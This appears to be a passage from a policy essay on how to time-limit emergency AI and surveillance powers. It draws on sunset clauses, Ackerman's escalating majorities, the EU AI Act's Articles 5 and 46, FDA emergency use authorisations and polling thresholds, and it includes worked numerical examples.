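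Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, doubted that either the expiry date or the official review of Australia's powers would have much effect. Parliament did drop the detention power, but only after 17 years, and the security service had never used it. Molloy (2021), in *Approach with Caution*, also questions how well sunset clauses protect democracy, with pandemic emergency laws in mind. One remedy is to require evidence before the vote. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, link expiry dates to monitoring and formal review of how a law has worked.

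Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows that activities allowed by a law can continue for a time after a sunset clause ends it. The section let American agencies target foreigners abroad without a court order for each person, and the agencies also collected those foreigners' messages with Americans. In April 2026, Republican defections defeated proposals to renew it for five years and for 18 months (Michigan Public, 2026). Congress passed short extensions instead, but did not pass a longer renewal before the section expired on 12 June.

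The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that surveillance continued after the repeal because existing court authorisations remain valid until they expire. The main programme's authorisation expires on 17 March 2027, nine months after the repeal, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. By November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to restore the law before that date. If they fail, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause.

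A transition period can be sensible, since investigators may be in the middle of a case. But a legislature that tells the public a camera system will end on a certain date should make the permits and contracts end on that date too.

### Bruce Ackerman's escalating majorities

A sunset clause does little if the governing party can renew the power whenever it likes. After the attacks of 2001, the American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a solution in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A government could detain suspects without the usual evidence after a terrorist attack, but only if a growing share of the legislature kept agreeing. He calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator". The last column applies the escalator to a parliament of 650 members, assuming all of them vote.

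| Stage | Approval needed | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | The executive acts alone | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 326 |
| Next two months | 60% | 390 |
| Next two months | 70% | 455 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 520 |

Ackerman expects the rising thresholds to change behaviour well before the 80% stage. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators who fear looking weak can vote for the emergency at first, when their votes make no difference, and point to that record when they later vote to end it. If the powers lapse, the threshold for declaring a new emergency falls in steps on the same timetable.

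Section 702 shows how demanding this is. In April 2026, the House passed the second short extension by 261 votes to 111, or 70.2% of those voting. That would barely have met the 70% threshold. Because the power was 18 years old, the 80% threshold would have applied long before then, and the vote fell short of it. Representatives might have voted differently under such a rule.

South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A majority of the National Assembly can approve a state of emergency and extend it once for up to three months, and any further extension needs 60% of the vote. Ackerman points out that a dominant party can meet a threshold that low on its own. When he wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%.

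The pandemic exposed a bigger weakness in the 60% rule, which did not apply because South Africa's government declared a "state of disaster" instead of a state of emergency. Under an ordinary statute, a minister could extend the state of disaster a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and it lasted just over two years. A rule for emergency AI would need to cover any system that skips the normal approval process, whatever the government calls the situation.

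Ackerman acknowledges that a government needing opposition votes has more reason to hide its mistakes, so he would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. He also accepts that the escalator may do little for an unpopular group with few allies in the legislature, and that it won't save civil liberties if attacks are frequent.

Other legal scholars objected to the basic idea. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) opposed the view that the ordinary constitution should be set aside in times of peril. David Cole argued that detaining people without suspicion is wrong no matter how many legislators approve it.

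The minority veto is also harder to justify for some AI systems than for others. At the last stage, 131 of 650 members could shut down software that was still finding flood victims. Ackerman designed the rule for detention, where there is a strong case for making it hard to continue. That case is just as strong for a system that tracks everyone's movements, but much weaker for one that analyzes satellite images of rivers.

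### Purpose limits and deletion

An expiry date cannot undo what officials do with data before it, as Singapore's police access and Henan's red health codes showed. Limiting what the data can be used for addresses this, but only if the limit binds the police as well as the agency that runs the system, and if someone outside the agency can see who has used the data. Requiring officials to delete the data then removes the temptation to find new uses for it later.

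Deletion is harder to define for AI, because a company can erase footage but keep the model it trained on that footage. Regulators can require companies to delete both. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo storage company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. An emergency law could likewise state whether a contractor may keep models trained on data from the deployment.

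### Emergency routes in the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes certain uses as high-risk, including software that decides which emergency calls to answer first. Providers normally have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before anyone uses the system. Under Article 46, a national authority may permit a particular system for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment, if there are exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life and health (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems*).

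The exception saves time, but the authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. In the most urgent cases, police or civil protection services can start using the system and request permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, the services must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

This makes emergency permission a temporary step before ordinary approval, so it should not become permanent by default. However, Article 46 sets no maximum number of days. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics and regulated products, providers also carry out the ordinary assessment themselves, without an outside examiner. Someone who accepted an AI system during a flood because they expected experts to check it properly later might be surprised that the company selling it did the checking.

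Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that a 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk obligations, which are in Sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter, to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency call triage. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Article 46 is in Section 5, so it appears to have kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. It will have little practical effect until the obligations it relaxes begin to apply, so a government that deploys a high-risk system in an emergency before December 2027 may not need the exception.

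Article 5 has a separate urgency rule for police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as matching live camera footage against a list of faces. The Act allows this only for a few purposes, including finding missing people and preventing an imminent threat to life, and only in countries whose own law permits it. Police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. In an urgent case they can begin without it, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025.

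The 24-hour limit is much stricter than anything in Article 46, although it applies only to the request, not to the judge's decision. The rule also covers each use separately. A city could get valid approval for one search after another and keep the cameras and software in place indefinitely, so the system as a whole would still need a sunset clause.

### Emergency authorisation of medical products in the United States

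American drug law has a more developed procedure for emergencies. When the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise an unapproved medical product for emergency use. The product must address a serious or life-threatening condition for which no adequate approved alternative is available. The evidence must make it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, and its known and potential benefits must outweigh its risks. The standard for full approval is higher, because it requires substantial evidence that a drug works.

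In March 2021 the FDA granted emergency use authorisation to an armband that used machine learning to screen people without symptoms for signs associated with COVID-19.

Authorisations can end while an emergency continues. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation that June, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to be effective. A product can also move to full approval, as Pfizer's vaccine did in August 2021, about eight months after its emergency authorisation.

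The general COVID-19 public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023, but emergency authorisations continued because they depended on separate declarations. When such a declaration ends, the authorisations under it end too, although patients already on a treatment may continue if their doctor considers it necessary. The health secretary must give advance notice. For COVID-19 devices, the FDA planned to give 180 days' notice so that manufacturers could apply for ordinary approval or withdraw their products.

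Public AI systems could follow the same sequence: a lower standard at first, continuing review, a notice period and then the ordinary test. They could also have an exception like the one for patients already in treatment, so that a rescue service could finish a search it had begun with an emergency system but not start new ones with it.

### How the review date can decide the outcome

All of these instruments require someone to choose a date. The British panel on the NHS COVID-19 app shows how much can depend on that choice. Net support is the supportive share minus the unsupportive share in the figures from Exley and colleagues. Suppose the government had promised to keep the app only if it passed a test of public support on a single review date.

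| Review date | Net support (points) | Keep if net support is positive | Keep if a majority is supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | +40 | Yes | Yes |
| November 2020 | +12 | Yes | No |
| March 2021 | +14 (or +1) | Yes | No |
| September 2021 | −12 | No | No |

Under the net support test, a review six months after the launch would have kept the app, and a review after a year would have closed it. Under the majority test, moving the review from October to November would have changed the result. An official who knew that support usually falls after a launch could set the review date to get the result they wanted.

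The lower figure for March uses the paper's underlying counts. With 1,613 respondents, the margin of error for net support was about 4 points, so a result of +1 would not show whether supporters outnumbered opponents. A good rule would specify in advance what happens when the result is that close.

The example assumes that a panel of smartphone users represents the public and that people who supported the app wanted to keep it, which the survey did not measure. It leaves out ambivalent people, who made up 28% to 36% of the panel on these dates. It also assumes that opinion would have followed the same course if people had known that the app's future depended on their answers.

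Requiring two readings in a row would reduce the influence of a single date. Net support was −5 in July 2021 and −12 in September, so a rule that closed the app after two negative readings would have closed it in September. Officials could still influence the result by how they spaced the surveys, but they would have less control than if they picked one day.

### How long to wait

A waiting period would let an emergency system run under temporary authority but prevent anyone from making it permanent until public opinion had settled. Sweden has a similar delay for constitutional amendments. Parliament normally has to pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between, and the proposal must first be submitted at least nine months before that election.

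A simple model gives a first estimate of how long to wait. Suppose a crisis raises acceptance by s points, and half of whatever remains of the shift disappears in every period of length h, its half-life. The time until only e points are left is:

**t = h × log₂(s/e)**

If acceptance rises by 16 points and the half-life is three months, 8 points remain after three months, 4 after six and 2 after nine. The formula also gives nine months, since 3 × log₂(16/2) = 9. Halving the rise to 8 points shortens the wait until 2 points remain by only three months, whereas doubling the half-life to six months doubles the wait to 18 months.

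The wait therefore depends heavily on the half-life, which is hard to measure. Suppose a survey three months after the peak finds that 10 of the 16 points remain. This implies a half-life of 4.4 months and a wait of about 13 months. But with a margin of error of 4 points, the true remainder could be between 6 and 14 points, and the wait between about 6 months and almost 4 years. Even this range holds only if the original 16 points and the pre-crisis baseline are exactly right.

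Real opinion does not always fade this way. Support for the NHS app recovered slightly in its first winter, and American willingness to give up civil liberties had risen again by 2011. If people have learned something true about a system, part of the shift should be permanent, so it would be a mistake to wait for it to disappear.

A new crisis can also lengthen the wait. Suppose that six months into the nine-month wait, when 4 points of the shift remain, another attack adds 10. The shift will then take a further 8.4 months to fall from 14 points to 2. With repeated attacks, the waiting period and the temporary authority might never end. Legislators should therefore set a minimum wait and a maximum period of temporary use, and require the system to be switched off by default when that period ends.

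### Writing a public-support condition

Some proposals make public support a formal requirement. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It would lift the prohibition only once there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. The statement does not define "strong public buy-in". A law would have to define it, and the definition could affect whether the requirement was met.

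Drafters would first have to decide whose support counts. A company might develop superintelligence in one country, but the consequences could reach everyone, so a vote of that country's citizens would leave out most of the people affected. A worldwide average would include them but could hide strong opposition in particular countries. A city's cameras raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since they may film some neighbourhoods much more than others. One solution is to require support in each heavily affected group as well as overall.

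The wording of the question matters just as much. If a law had required 60% support for a pause in September 2026, the pause would have failed on the CBS News poll (55%) but passed on the Quinnipiac poll (77%), which mentioned evaluating safety. An independent body should therefore set the question's wording in advance, name the actual system and its safeguards, and specify how to count people who are unsure. A citizens' jury could test whether people keep the same view after hearing the arguments.

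Frequent polling gives a more current picture of public support, but it also creates more opportunities to reach the required level by luck. Suppose the law requires 60% support, true support stays at 57%, and pollsters interview a new random sample of 1,000 people every three months. Each poll has about a 3% chance of reaching 60%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 polls over five years reaches it is about 43%. Requiring two successful polls in a row would cut the chance of meeting the requirement during those five years to between 1% and 2%.

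The level of public support required should depend on how easily a decision can be reversed. A simple majority might be enough to keep an app that people can delete and that parliament will review in six months. Permission to build superintelligence might be impossible to withdraw, so a single month of favorable polls would be a poor basis for it. "Strong" buy-in would more reasonably mean a large majority that lasted for several years, including a period when no crisis was making people unusually keen or afraid.

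### Whether rights should depend on polls

One objection to requiring public support is that a popular system can still be unjust. Britain's parliament twice renewed the detention of foreign suspects before the courts intervened. The detainees were a small group of foreigners who could not vote. Requiring public support would not have protected them, and neither would requiring a larger majority for each renewal if most legislators approved.

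The objection is right about any rule that treats public support as sufficient. Rights need protection that does not depend on a majority, and some constitutions provide it even in emergencies. Ackerman notes that Germany's constitution forbids any interference with the constitutional court's work, and that South Africa's lists rights the government must still respect. Claims about safety also need independent evidence, because a poll can't show whether facial recognition software misidentifies people.

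Public support can still be a necessary condition. A system would then have to respect basic rights, pass a safety test and have enough support, and failing any of these would be a reason to end it. This works for an optional surveillance measure. It would be wrong for a system that protects people's rights, such as one that translates emergency warnings for a linguistic minority, because the majority could withdraw the protection. In such cases, low support in a poll might trigger a public review but should not end the service.

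### When delay costs lives

Rules that slow governments down can also lead to deaths. According to research cited by Exley and colleagues, the NHS app prevented about a million infections and 10,000 deaths in its first year. If the government had waited nine months to see whether support would last, about 7,500 more people could have died, assuming the app prevented deaths at a steady rate.

This is a strong argument against delaying the use of a system in an emergency, but the government can launch the app at once and apply the waiting period only to the decision about keeping it permanently. If the app is still saving lives when its temporary authority runs out, it should also be easier to defend, provided officials have collected the evidence.

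An end date that nobody can move would be more dangerous. Ackerman describes such a rule in Poland's constitution, which limits a state of emergency to 90 days, plus one extension of up to 60. He argues that requiring an emergency to end after 150 days, whatever is happening, invites officials to break the law. Repeated short renewals avoid that problem, but they depend on legislators being willing to vote no.

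Legislators may also fail to vote in time because of a dispute unrelated to the system, while a search for earthquake survivors is still going on. The law could allow one automatic extension of, say, two weeks, during which operators could continue existing rescues but not add new uses or share the data with anyone else.
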